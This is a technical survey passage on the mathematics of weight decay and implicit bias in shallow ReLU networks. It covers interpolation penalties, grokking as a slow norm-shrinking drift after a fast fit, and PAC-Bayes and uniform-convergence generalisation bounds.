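*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the functions that tie for the smallest penalty among those that fit the data, for networks with an unpenalised linear term. Between two neighbouring interior training points, such a function must be straight unless the straight lines joining the data bend the same way at both points, upwards or downwards. In that case it may curve in that direction, within limits set by the neighbouring lines.

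None of the tied functions is steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. Hanin uses this to show that if the true function has slope at most L and we observe it without noise at m evenly spaced points in [0, 1], every tied function is within 2L/m of it everywhere. For L = 1 and 100 points, the error is at most 0.02. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor without knowing more about the true function.

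Small changes to the penalty can break the tie. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, include the hidden biases in the penalty and again leave a linear term unpenalised. The penalty becomes ∫√(1 + x²)|f″(x)| dx, so corners farther from zero are penalised more. They prove that the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is then unique and, under some conditions on the data, has the fewest corners possible for a perfect fit. The table compares the two functions from the example under several penalties.

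| Penalty | One corner, at 1.5 | Corners at 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, biases free | 2 | 2 |
| Path norm | 2 | 2 |
| L2, biases included | 3.61 | 3.65 |
| L1 on all weights, biases free | 2.83 | 4 |

The path norm, Σₖ |aₖ|‖wₖ‖, is the L2 penalty on the units after the best rescaling. It favours the same functions as the L2 penalty, but rescaling a unit does not change it. With an L1 penalty on all the weights, rescaling can reduce a unit's penalty to 2√(|a||w|), so one large corner has a smaller penalty than two small ones of the same total size. With many inputs, the L1 penalty also favours units that depend on only a few of them, whereas rotating the inputs does not change the L2 penalty. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) constructs a penalty from powers of the weights whose global minimisers are exactly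 the sparsest networks that fit the data.

A two-layer linear network with several outputs is a matrix factorisation, so the L2 penalty again becomes a nuclear norm. Here, that norm favours maps whose outputs all depend on the same few combinations of inputs. Savarese and colleagues left open which functions the penalty favours in ReLU networks with several outputs.

Large gradient descent steps can limit a weighted version of the path norm without any penalty. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) consider weights at which gradient descent with step size η is stable, meaning that the loss surface is not too sharply curved for steps of that size. At zero training error, the weighted path norm is then at most 1/η − ½ (for a loss of half the mean squared error). The weighting depends on the data and is small for units that separate only a few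 examples from the rest. The bound therefore constrains networks little when the data lie on a sphere, where a separate unit can pick out each example. For such data, Liang and colleagues construct stable networks that fit every training example perfectly, so stability alone cannot guarantee generalisation there.

### Many inputs

With d inputs, a unit bends the function along a whole hyperplane (a line when d = 2). Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, find the cost with the Radon transform, which also underlies medical CT scans. For a direction u and an offset t, the transform integrates f over the hyperplane u·x = t. If d is odd, f is smooth enough and the network has a free linear term, then

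R(f) = γ ∫∫ |∂ᵈ⁺¹ Radon f(u, t) / ∂tᵈ⁺¹| du dt

with γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)). Two of the d + 1 derivatives turn each unit into a spike along its hyperplane. The other d − 1 separate the contributions of hyperplanes that cross at the same point. For d = 1, the hyperplanes are single points and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|.

Shrinking a function to a fraction ε of its width, while keeping its height the same, multiplies its weight decay penalty by 1/ε. In three dimensions, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)², set to zero outside the unit ball, has a penalty of about 46, and the same bump with radius 0.1 has a penalty of about 463. Ongie and colleagues point out that, without this increase, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty would just put a spike on each data point.

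Networks with one hidden layer can approximate some simple shapes, such as the pyramid ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), arbitrarily well only if their weights, and so the weight decay penalty, grow without limit. A network with two hidden layers can compute this pyramid exactly with finite weights. Depth therefore changes which functions have a small penalty.

*Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (Parhi and Nowak, 2020) considers all functions with a finite penalty, including those that need infinitely many hidden units. It proves that at least one of the functions that fit the data with the smallest penalty is a ReLU network with at most n − d − 1 hidden units plus a linear function. For the tent, n = 3 and d = 1, so one unit should be enough, and the tent is indeed x − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

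Kernel methods have a similar theorem, but there the solution is unique and combines n functions k(x, xᵢ), which the kernel and the training inputs fix in advance. In the network, the answers also influence where the units go. Ongie and colleagues prove that no kernel can reproduce the network's cost. Every kernel norm obeys the parallelogram law,

‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖²

Let f and g be ReLU units with penalty 1, without biases, whose directions are neither equal nor opposite. Their sum and their difference each have penalty 2, so the left side of the parallelogram law is 8 and the right side is 4. The network's penalty adds up like an L1 norm, so relying on a few well-chosen directions keeps it low.

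### A task where the penalised network needs less data

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task that this preference makes learnable from many fewer training examples. Each input has d coordinates. The first two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for the label +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for the label −1. All four cases are equally likely, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs independent of the label.

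Four hidden units are enough to compute the label:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), plus a small L2 penalty with coefficient λ. Wei and colleagues prove that, for homogeneous networks of any depth, the global minimiser attains the largest normalised margin as λ goes to zero. The normalised margin is the smallest y f(x) on the training set after rescaling all the weights together to length 1. The four units above have squared weights adding up to 8 and outputs of ±1, so the best margin is at least 1/8 for every d. The bound on test error is proportional to the length of the inputs, here √(d − 1), divided by the margin and by √n. The test error is therefore at most of order √(d/n), and a number of examples proportional to d is enough for any fixed accuracy.

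With the fixed tangent kernel, the error stays above a constant with high probability for any n up to d². The label equals x₁² − x₂², but the kernel treats all coordinates alike and cannot give more weight to the first two, so with too few examples it fits the labels largely through the random coordinates. For d = 1,000, the kernel still fails with a million examples, while the network's error bound is about 0.03 times a constant.

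The theorem compares a fixed kernel with the best penalised network. It does not show that the penalty is necessary, since an unpenalised network might also find the two useful coordinates if its initial weights are small. In a simulation, Wei and colleagues trained a network with and without the penalty from large initial weights (variance 1), on 200 examples with 20 inputs each. The training error reached zero within 50 steps. Over 20,000 steps, the penalised network moved further from its initial weights and reached a larger margin and a higher test accuracy than the unpenalised one.

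### When weight decay leaves the kernel in place

A network can stay in the lazy regime even when it is trained with a penalty. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2020) studies an infinitely wide network trained with weight decay and Gaussian noise added at every step. The network's output is S times the average over its units, where S is the earlier product msα² that determines whether training is lazy or rich.

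Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, while noise spreads them out. Here the noise strength is set so that the two balance at a Gaussian of variance 1, which is also the starting distribution. Individual weights can move far from where they began, but if S is large, their distribution hardly changes. Neither does the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network, which depends only on that distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that the training loss falls exponentially to a level of order λ²/S² or below, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and starting distributions stays of order 1/S².

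In effect, the penalty now applies to changes in the distribution of the weights. A function has a low penalty if the network can compute it by slightly changing the proportions of its random starting units. A network whose units all point in four exact directions, as in Wei and colleagues' task, is infinitely far from the starting distribution by this measure.

For typical data, the theorem requires S to be of order n³d, which is about ten million for 100 examples with ten inputs, ignoring constants. It also assumes a smooth, bounded activation, which excludes ReLU. Wei and colleagues also analyse noisy training in an infinitely wide network, but with far weaker noise, equivalent to replacing a tiny fraction of the units at random at each step. They prove that this procedure gets close to the global minimum in time polynomial in d and the required accuracy, but their proof also needs a smoother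 activation than ReLU. Whether weight decay leads to new features therefore depends on the output scale and the noise as well as on λ.

### Whether training finds the cheapest network

The formulas for R(f) describe global minimisers, and gradient descent on a finite network may not reach one. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) works out how wide a two-layer ReLU network must be to make reaching one likely. It divides the space of weights into regions in which each unit is active on a fixed set of training examples and has an outgoing weight of fixed sign. If the width is at least of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ), up to a logarithmic factor, nearly every region contains a global minimum of the penalised loss and no bad local minimum (one that is not global).

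The proof treats the random start as a lottery. Some global minimiser uses only n + 1 units, each with a particular activation pattern. If the starting network already has units with all these patterns, its region contains a global minimum. The number of possible patterns is at most

4 Σᵢ C(n − 1, i), with i running from 0 to d − 1

where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n − 1. For 100 examples with ten inputs, this is about 8 trillion, and the network needs at least a comparable number of units to be likely to have the right ones. Without a penalty, a width of order n/d, or about ten here, is enough to make regions with bad local minima rare. The penalty makes the problem harder because there are very many perfect fits but few of the smallest size.

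The enormous width can be necessary when the inputs are at right angles to each other. Gradient flow then never changes which examples a unit responds to, and a global minimum requires two particular response patterns among the units. If λ is not too large, a network with m units reaches a global minimum with probability at most m/2^(n*), where n* is the number of positive or of negative answers, whichever is larger. With 100 examples, half of them positive, and a million units, the probability is below one in a billion, whatever the initialisation scale.

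Even a sufficiently wide network can miss the global minimum if its initial weights are too small. Boursier and colleagues prove this for a family of data sets with d ≥ 3 inputs and d examples, whose answers come from a linear rule. For small enough α and λ, all the active hidden units turn towards a single direction early in training. They then grow and fit the data together, and the final network computes a single ReLU unit. This solution is sparse, but its weights are not the smallest possible, and a network with two directions would have a lower penalised loss. The penalty does not separate the units again. The result holds at any width m ≥ 2, with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m.

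Large initial weights avoid this early alignment. The network fits the data while its activation patterns are still close to random, and the penalty then slowly shrinks the weights while the fit stays nearly perfect. If nearly every region contains a global minimum, the network has a good chance of ending at one. Boursier and colleagues support this with experiments but do not prove it. In one experiment with five inputs and 100 hidden units, networks with large initial weights fitted the data after about 1,000 passes, but their incoming weights kept pointing in many directions until about ten million passes. With small initial weights, the incoming weights lined up within the first 1,000 passes, and the weights could end up larger overall.

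The width theorem doesn't account for the sizes of the regions it counts, although a Gaussian initialisation is more likely to land in a large one. Boursier and colleagues found that smaller widths were sometimes enough with Gaussian initialisation. They suspect that narrower networks often end with weights only slightly larger than the minimum and may still generalise well, but how close these networks come to the minimum is an open question.

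## Theorems on training time: the start decides the first fit, the penalty moves it later

When λ is small, the penalty affects the weights much less than the training error does until the network has nearly fitted its data. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, as λ goes to zero, training by gradient flow splits into a fast phase, which follows the path it would take without a penalty, and a slow phase, which shrinks the weights while keeping the fit.

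### A fast fit and a slow drift

Let w_λ(t) be the weights at time t with a penalty of strength λ, and w₀(t) the weights without one, from the same start. The two paths separate slowly:

‖w_λ(t) − w₀(t)‖ ≤ λ t e^(ct) B

Here c limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights change, and B limits the size of the weights. For any fixed t, the bound goes to zero as λ does. It also goes to zero at t = log(1/λ)/(2c). This time grows without limit as λ shrinks, so the unpenalised path comes arbitrarily close to its end point by then. The start therefore determines the first fit just as it would without a penalty.

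The slow phase takes a time of order 1/λ. In the new time unit τ = λt, the fast phase shrinks to an instant, and from then on the weights follow

dw/dτ = −P(w)w

starting from the end point of the unpenalised path. The penalty pulls the weights in the direction −w. The projection P(w) keeps the part of this pull that runs along the surface of stationary points (where the gradient of the empirical risk is zero) and removes the part that leads off the surface.

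*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the projection with the two-weight model trained to output 2 on the input (1, 1). Starting from (−1, 1), training first brings the weights to about (0, 2), on the line of perfect fits. There the penalty pulls them in the direction (0, −2), which is the sum of (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The training error counteracts the (−1, −1) part, which would move the weights off the line, but not the (1, −1) part, which changes no training prediction. The weights therefore slide along the line to (1, 1), where the penalty's pull is perpendicular to the line. In Musat's runs, the training loss became very low within about 10 steps, while the test loss took a few hundred.

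When the set of perfect fits is a curved surface, the same split happens at every point on it. Musat proves that near this surface, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and any direction along the surface is at most a constant times the distance to the surface. The loss therefore keeps the weights close to the surface but barely affects how they move along it. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) describes the same process, using the flat directions of the loss at one point as a local approximation to the surface.

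### Why a vanishing penalty differs from no penalty

The drift changes the function that the diagonal network learns from the training input (1, 2) and the answer 5. Starting from α = 1, training without a penalty ends at the coefficients (0.92, 2.04). With a penalty, αe^(−λt) replaces α, so the coefficients move to (0.52, 2.24) at λt = 1 and (0.16, 2.42) at λt = 2.3, and approach (0, 2.5) for small λ.

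The result depends on the order in which λ goes to zero and t goes to infinity. If λ goes to zero first, the penalty disappears before it can act, and letting t go to infinity then gives (0.92, 2.04). If t goes to infinity first, the drift always finishes, and letting λ go to zero then gives (0, 2.5). The predictions on the new input (1, 0) are 0.92 and 0, respectively. Boursier and colleagues identify grokking with cases where the two orders give different results.

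In a real run, λ and the training time t are both finite, and the product λt measures how far the drift has gone. For example, 10,000 steps of gradient descent with η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴ give λt = 0.1, so the drift has hardly begun.

In the example, the sum of the squared weights starts at 4, rises to 5.06 during the fit and then falls to 2.5 in the slow phase.

The drift stops where the penalty's gradient is perpendicular to the surface. That point may be only a local minimum of the norm. Boursier and colleagues prove that if the drift converges to a strict local minimum, runs with small enough λ stay close to it indefinitely. A network can therefore be permanently affected by which valley of perfect fits it entered, even when its entry point within that valley no longer matters.

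### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a smooth loss, so it does not cover ReLU networks, but they can behave similarly. Boursier and colleagues trained 100 ReLU units on ten points from a sum of three ReLUs, with λ = 10⁻³. The network fitted the points by time 1, its weights began to shrink around time 1,000, and by about time 100,000 its predictions between the points had become much better.

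The unpenalised path must also stay bounded. This excludes classification tasks where the network can separate the classes perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit and the path has no end point from which a slow phase could start.

Finally, the stationary points must form a smooth surface, and the loss must curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction off it. The surface may consist of local minima with a positive training error, in which case the drift shrinks the weights without reducing that error.

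The smoothness condition can fail in the models where the drift is most useful. Musat proves that for smooth enough networks and almost every choice of training answers, the set of perfect fits has no singular points, which are points where the set might not be a smooth surface. Answers from a sparse rule without noise can be among the exceptions. If a diagonal network fits n examples with fewer than n non-zero coefficients, small changes to its weights can move the n training outputs in fewer than n independent directions, which makes the point singular. The theorem about the drift then describes how the network approaches such a solution but not whether it reaches it, which Boursier and colleagues leave as an open problem.

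In their matrix experiment, they trained a model on half the entries of a rank-three 20 × 20 matrix, with λ = 10⁻³. The model fitted those entries at about time 1. From about time 100, all but three of its singular values began to fall towards zero, and by time 10,000 the drift had brought the model to the full matrix.

### How long a large start lasts

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, work out when the change happens if the starting weights are large. They consider smooth D-homogeneous networks whose initial output is zero. For most of the early period the weights are close to

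αe^(−λt) × (the starting direction)

The weights can shrink a great deal while their direction hardly changes. As long as αe^(−λt) is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, for the same reason that a large α makes training lazy. The lazy regime ends when the remaining scale is about 1, at

t ≈ (1/λ) log α

Making α ten times larger adds only 2.3/λ to this time, whereas halving λ doubles it. The table shows the training of the diagonal network from the last example, with α = 100 and λ = 0.001. The formula gives t ≈ 4,605 for these values.

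| Time | Remaining scale | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,303 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4,605 | 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 6,908 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 9,210 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |

Lyu and colleagues prove a general version for the limit where α goes to infinity and λ shrinks as a power of α. For any small positive number c, the network at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ computes the function that the fixed tangent kernel selects. At some time between (log α)/λ and (1 + c)(log α)/λ, its weights nearly satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest perfect fit. These conditions do not guarantee that the fit is the smallest.

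The transition they call sharp is sharp only relative to the wait before it. The remaining scale takes 2.2/λ to fall from 3 to 1/3, whatever α is. This is about half the waiting time for α = 100 and a sixth for α = 1,000,000.

Lyu and colleagues trained a matrix model on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, with α = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.1. The formula predicts a transition after about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the training entries in about ten steps, and the test loss dropped after roughly a million. The early kernel solution fills every unobserved entry with zero unless its mirror image across the diagonal is known, so the test loss has to be high at first.

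Their theorem also covers separable classification, which Boursier and colleagues exclude. The early classifier has the largest margin that the fixed kernel allows, and the late one approaches the first-order conditions for maximising the network's own margin. In a diagonal network, the classifier therefore changes from maximising the L2 margin to maximising the L1 margin, if the late solution is a global optimum. Lyu and colleagues tested this change with labels that depended on three of 100,000 coordinates. Ignoring constants, standard bounds require about 300,000 examples for the L2 solution and about 100 for the L1 solution. With 256 examples, the network fitted them early but predicted poorly on test data, and its test accuracy rose to 100% much later.

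The two theorems complement each other. Lyu and colleagues' theorem requires a large initialisation and does not cover training after the transition window. Boursier and colleagues' theorem allows any initialisation with a bounded path and covers regression through the end of training, but it does not identify the first fit as the kernel solution.

### From shrinking weights to shared directions

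Neither theorem shows what happens to individual ReLU units during the drift. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu and colleagues study this for two-layer networks that have one input and start in the lazy regime. Their penalty includes the hidden biases.

For a unit with direction u, the important quantity is how its response correlates with the current training errors eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ:

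q(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ ReLU(u·xᵢ)

where xᵢ now includes a constant 1 for the bias. Consider a unit whose outgoing weight is positive and equal to the length of its incoming weights. Its contribution A, the product of the two, then changes as

dA/dt = −2A(λ + 2q(u))

The unit keeps its size only where q(u) = −λ/2. Where q(u) is higher, the penalty shrinks the unit. The unit also turns towards directions where q is lower. The same thing happens in condensation from a small start, except that the errors there are as large as the answers, while here they are the small ones the penalty leaves.

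Training goes through three stages:

- **Fitting.** The errors fall quickly to about −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the tangent kernel matrix divided by n. The units hardly turn.
- **Shrinkage.** The penalty shrinks the units, and the kernel falls at first roughly as e^(−2λt). A weaker kernel leaves larger errors, so q grows roughly as e^(2λt) and pulls the units more strongly towards its low points.
- **Condensation.** The sizes settle, and units close to the same low point converge on a common direction exponentially fast.

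Xu and colleagues trained 200 units on four points from a target made of two ReLUs. The training loss reached its minimum after 447 passes through the data, when the units' directions were still widely scattered. Their sizes levelled off after about 16,000 passes. By 80,000 passes, the surviving units had formed tight groups and the function was close to the target.

The proof for the last stage assumes that the units are already balanced and near a low point that moves slowly, and that each unit keeps responding to the same examples. Xu and colleagues support these assumptions with experiments but do not prove that training reaches such a state. The shared directions may also differ from those of the true function, and in further experiments the networks ended with more directions than the true function had.

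### Why a smaller norm need not mean better predictions

All these results describe optimisation. Boursier and colleagues assume nothing about where the data come from, and they point out that their theorem alone does not imply that test loss improves. For that, they rely on a separate observation that networks with smaller weights often generalise better.

The same L2 penalty can lead to different solutions in different models. In the (1, 2) example, it moves linear regression towards (1, 2) and the diagonal network towards (0, 2.5). The late improvement depends on whether the true function has a low penalty in the model being trained.

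In homogeneous classifiers, a good solution cannot be told from a bad one by its norm alone. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the norm but leaves every predicted class the same, so the same classifier exists at every non-zero norm. Lyu and colleagues raise this as an objection to explanations in which networks generalise once their norm enters a favourable range.

They also built a case where the late solution is much worse, which they call misgrokking. Each input is a Gaussian vector, shifted along a random direction so that a wide gap separates the two classes. The L2 margin suits these data better than the L1 margin, which favours sparse rules, because the random direction is not sparse. A diagonal network trained on 32 examples first reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. With further training, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance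 level. Stopping early would have been better, but there was no way to see this from the training data alone.

The norm can also rise while predictions improve. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 97) with an L1 or nuclear-norm penalty instead of the L2 penalty. The networks still generalised late, and with the L1 penalty their L2 norm grew after they had memorised the examples. On a sparse linear problem, an L1 penalty recovered the rule but an L2 penalty did not at any initialisation scale, although it did produce a sudden late change in the test error.

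Notsawo and colleagues prove that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) for a broad class of penalties, if the loss near the initial weights is steep enough for training to fit the data without moving the weights far. The network then generalises late only if the penalty favours a property of the true rule, such as sparsity. A delay of this length shows that a penalty is slowly moving the weights, but not that the L2 norm is the right thing to reduce.

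### A delay without a penalty

In classification, training without weight decay keeps increasing the margin after the network has fitted every label, so the network can still leave the kernel solution, but this can be extremely slow. When Lyu and colleagues removed the penalty from a network learning addition modulo 97, test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% between times of roughly 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. They could reach such times only by increasing the step size as the loss fell.

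Gning and Dohmatob, in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a delay with a different cause. Each label y is +1 or −1. One input coordinate, the core feature, equals εy for a small ε, so it reveals the label exactly but is tiny. The other d coordinates, z, are Gaussian noise unrelated to the label. The model is

f(x) = uv·(εy) + w·z = θy + w·z, with θ = εuv

and training uses the squared loss. The noise weights w are the fast variables. They change at rates that do not depend on ε, and they soon fit as much of the training labels as they can. The coefficient θ is the slow variable. Its growth rate is proportional to ε and to whatever part of the labels the noise weights cannot fit, a fraction of about 1 − d/n. When u and v start equal and the fast phase is over,

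dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − d/n)θ(1 − θ) − 2λθ

As θ grows, it accounts for more of the fit, and the noise weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ. Without a penalty, θ tends to 1, so the model generalises late. With a penalty, θ tends to 1 − b, where b = λ/(ε(1 − d/n)), or to zero if b is 1 or more.

The table applies their asymptotic formulas to 400 examples, 360 noise coordinates and ε = 0.01, with θ starting at 0.01.

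| λ | Final θ | Final test accuracy | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 3,900 |
| 0.0002 | 0.8 | 91% | never |
| 0.001 | 0 | 50% | never |

In this model, a larger λ lengthens the delay before generalisation and eventually prevents it as λ grows, whereas it shortens the delay in models where the penalty causes the late improvement. The difference arises because a tiny core feature needs large weights. To reach θ = 1, u and v must both be 10, so their squares add up to 200, while the squared noise weights add up to only about 9 after the fast phase. In simulations with these settings, Gning and Dohmatob confirmed that the model generalises late without a penalty and fails to reach 95% at λ = 0.001.

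This seems to contradict Boursier and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, but the two papers measure fit differently. After the fast phase in this example, the model classifies about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, but its mean squared error is still about a tenth of that of a model that always predicts zero. At that point the model has memorised its data as measured by accuracy, and it generalises later, but the loss shows that it is still fitting the data.

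The delay also requires fewer noise coordinates than examples. With more noise coordinates than examples, the noise weights can fit every label exactly, so no error remains to make θ grow. If ε is small enough, any penalty then shrinks θ to zero, and test accuracy ends at 50%.

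## Generalisation bounds: what weight size and distance from the start can guarantee

Most of the theorems on nonlinear networks describe which solution training reaches without giving a number for its test error. A generalisation bound supplies such a number. It is a theorem of the form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

test error ≤ training error + a term computed from the network, the training data and δ

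In this section, the error is the fraction of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A bound of 1 or more is vacuous because every classifier satisfies it. With two equally common classes, a bound between 0.5 and 1 is not much more useful, since random guessing already gets an error of about 0.5.

### Why counting weights fails

For a single classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, the extra term is √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.025, it is 0.006. But training uses the data to select a classifier, so the bound has to hold for every classifier it could have selected. With N candidates, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ). For a network with 471,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, ln N ≈ 10.4 million, and the extra term grows to 9.7.

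The standard refinement replaces ln N with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the network can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that this is usually at least the number of weights in the network. With 55,000 digit images of 784 pixels each, a network with 72 hidden units already has more weights than there are images, which makes the bound vacuous. Large networks can also fit random labels, so a useful bound must depend on something that distinguishes solutions trained on real labels from those trained on random ones.

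### From the size of the weights to the distance travelled

In the late 1990s, Bartlett proved bounds for sigmoid networks that depend on the magnitude of the weights, the depth and the margin, but not on the number of weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examine a later bound of this kind for ReLU networks. In it, the test error is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below μ, plus a constant (and logarithmic factors) times

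(B D √m / (μ√n)) · Πₖ ‖Wₖ‖₂ · √( Σₖ ‖Wₖ − Wₖ(0)‖² / ‖Wₖ‖₂² )

Here B is the length of the longest input, D the number of layers and m the width. The margin is how far the correct class's output exceeds the next highest. The spectral norm ‖Wₖ‖₂ is the most that layer k can stretch a vector, so the product of these norms limits how steep the whole network can be. A steep network with small margins gets a large bound. Doubling all the weights of a homogeneous network multiplies both the product and the margins by 2^D, so rescaling a classifier cannot improve this part of the bound.

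The last factor measures how far each layer has moved from its starting weights Wₖ(0). The reference point can be zero, a random start or anything else that does not depend on the training data, but the random start is usually the better choice. With He initialisation, the squared weights of a square layer already add up to about 2m before training, so a bound based on their size grows with the width even if training hardly changes them. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, therefore proposed measuring a network's effective capacity relative to its particular random start. They found experimentally that stochastic gradient descent keeps the distance from the start small, but left open why, and whether this is enough to explain generalisation.

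### A PAC-Bayes bound centred on the start

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a random network, whose weights come from a distribution Q that may depend on the data. They compare Q with a prior, a distribution fixed before training. Let ê be the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and e their average test error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

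ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) ≤ (KL + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

The left side grows as e rises above ê, so the inequality limits how large e can be. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to the prior's.

Let the prior be a Gaussian centred on the start w₀ with standard deviation s for every weight, and let Q be the same Gaussian moved to the trained weights w. At a point v, the logarithm of the ratio is

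(‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²) / (2s²)

When we draw v from Q, ‖v − w‖² averages Ps², where P is the number of weights, and ‖v − w₀‖² averages ‖w − w₀‖² + Ps². The Ps² terms cancel, which leaves

KL = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²)

The number of weights no longer appears. A larger s reduces the complexity term but adds more noise to the trained weights, which can raise ê.

The table gives the bound for δ = 0.025, assuming that training on 55,000 examples moves the weights a distance of 10 and that the noisy networks have a training error of 2.8%. The last row centres the prior on zero instead. It is for a one-hidden-layer network with 471,000 weights, whose starting weight vector has a length of about 24, and it assumes that training moves the weights at right angles to that vector.

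| Centre of the prior | s | KL | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 1,250 | 8% |
| Start | 0.1 | 5,000 | 16% |
| Start | 0.05 | 20,000 | 38% |
| Zero | 0.1 | 34,500 | 53% |

Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds of this kind for real networks. They trained six ReLU networks, with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the centre of Q and a separate noise level for each weight to minimise the bound. The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the noisy networks' measured test errors were 3.2% to 3.5%. For a network trained on random labels, KL was about 201,000 and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

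These guarantees cover the noisy networks, not the original ones, although the original weights lay well within the range of the noise. Dziugaite and Roy report that a prior centred on zero gave much worse bounds. Their explanation is that reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and the random start already fixes one ordering. This can account for only part of the gain in the table, because correcting for all the orderings of 600 hidden units would lower KL by at most ln(600!), about 3,240, whereas moving the centre from zero to the random start lowers it by 29,500.

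Adding an explicit penalty did not make the older bounds useful. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated one based on a path norm, using starting weights 400 times smaller than usual so that the bound would not start out vacuous. Without a penalty, it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. Penalising the path norm kept the bound below 1 only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at 20% or more, and even then the bound guaranteed no better performance than guessing. A brief trial of L1 and L2 penalties gave similar results.

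### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound can be too large and still be informative if it rises and falls with the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether bounds do this by varying the number of training examples, n. They trained a five-layer network of width 1,024 on digit images, one example at a time, until it classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the distance from the start grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. As a result, ten times as much data reduced the test error 2.7-fold but increased the bounds almost fivefold.

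Choosing a better reference point would not solve this, because two networks trained from the same initialisation on different samples also ended farther apart as n grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth depends partly on the training settings.

### When uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds. It requires training and test error to be close for all candidate classifiers at once, on almost every data set. They construct a linear classifier for which this requirement fails even if the only candidates are those that training returns.

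Each input has a small signal part, 2yu with ‖u‖² = 1/n, and a noise part z made of many Gaussian coordinates whose variances add up to 32. Training starts from zero and takes a single gradient step of size 1, which gives the signal weights 2nu and the noise weights Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, y f(x) behaves as follows:

- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise a random amount of about ±1, so the classifier is wrong about once in 25,000 inputs.
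- On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because zᵢ is part of the weights.
- On a training example with zᵢ replaced by −zᵢ, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong.

In the last case, the classifier is wrong on every point in a data set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this flipped data set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may ignore a small fraction of data sets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier, so some data set and its flipped version both remain. The bound must then cover a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every point in the flipped data set wrong, which makes the bound nearly vacuous.

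A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units showed the same behaviour on two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more training data, but when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified them all. They conjecture that large networks learn a simple boundary with many tiny fluctuations around the training data. Adding noise to the weights may smooth out these fluctuations, which would explain why bounds for noisy networks can succeed.

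The theorem is consistent with classical learning theory. Uniform convergence is necessary when a problem must be learnable under every data distribution, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that it can still fail for one algorithm on one distribution.

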